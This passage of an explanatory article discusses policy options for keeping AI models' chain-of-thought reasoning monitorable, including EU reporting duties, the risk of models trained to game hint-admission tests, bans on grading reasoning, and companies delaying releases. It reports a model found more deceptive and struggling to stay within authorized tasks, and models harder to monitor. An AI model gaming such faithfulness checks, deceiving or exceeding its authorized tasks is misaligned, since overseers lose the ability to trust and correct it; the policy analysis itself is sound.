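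Europe has gone furthest towards a legal duty to report. TNW explains that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns the monitorability reporting requested in the 2025 position paper into a filing to the AI Office, which oversees such models. A confidential filing would protect trade secrets, but it wouldn't show developers that their rivals were still keeping their models' reasoning readable. Developers need that assurance if they are to do the same.

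Any legal standard would have to rely on some measurement, which would give developers a reason to train for it. If regulators tested whether models admit to using planted hints, companies could teach models to mention hints without making the rest of their reasoning more faithful. Sivakumaran and colleagues saw this happen in one of their models. Regulators could change the tests often and keep some secret, but doing so would take considerable technical skill.

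A simple ban on grading chains of thought would be easier to enforce, at least for a company with a scanner like OpenAI's, but it wouldn't address other influences on a model's reasoning. Redwood Research points out that rewarding a model's outputs can also change its reasoning, and that models trained on older models' text may inherit their faults. The reviewer thought these effects might well matter more than the small amount of accidental grading, and warned activists and company staff against focusing too much on that one mistake.

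A ban on recurrent depth would be too broad, because it would rule out designs with a few loops that save computing power and hide little. A minimum level of measured monitorability would be fairer, but nobody has shown what level is safe. Laws also differ between countries, so a country with strict rules may worry about losing business to countries without them. That worry is a reason for international agreement, which Pachocki also calls for.

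### When companies accept delay

Companies sometimes put safety ahead of a release date, even in a very competitive market. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

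In November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident had forced the delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which suggests that one company can do little to slow the field alone.

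Pachocki expects voluntary slowdowns to become common until developers share safety standards. But developers also face pressure not to slow down. Pachocki doesn't think greatly speeding up AI research is right for the field in the short term, but he says OpenAI is working towards AI that improves itself because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

These delays are only indirect evidence about transparency. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behavior, but it released the original Astra even though its own tests had found that model harder to monitor than Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, so the gap between releases was short. A delay costs a company some weeks of sales, while giving up a more efficient but opaque architecture would raise the cost of every model it trains and every answer it sells.
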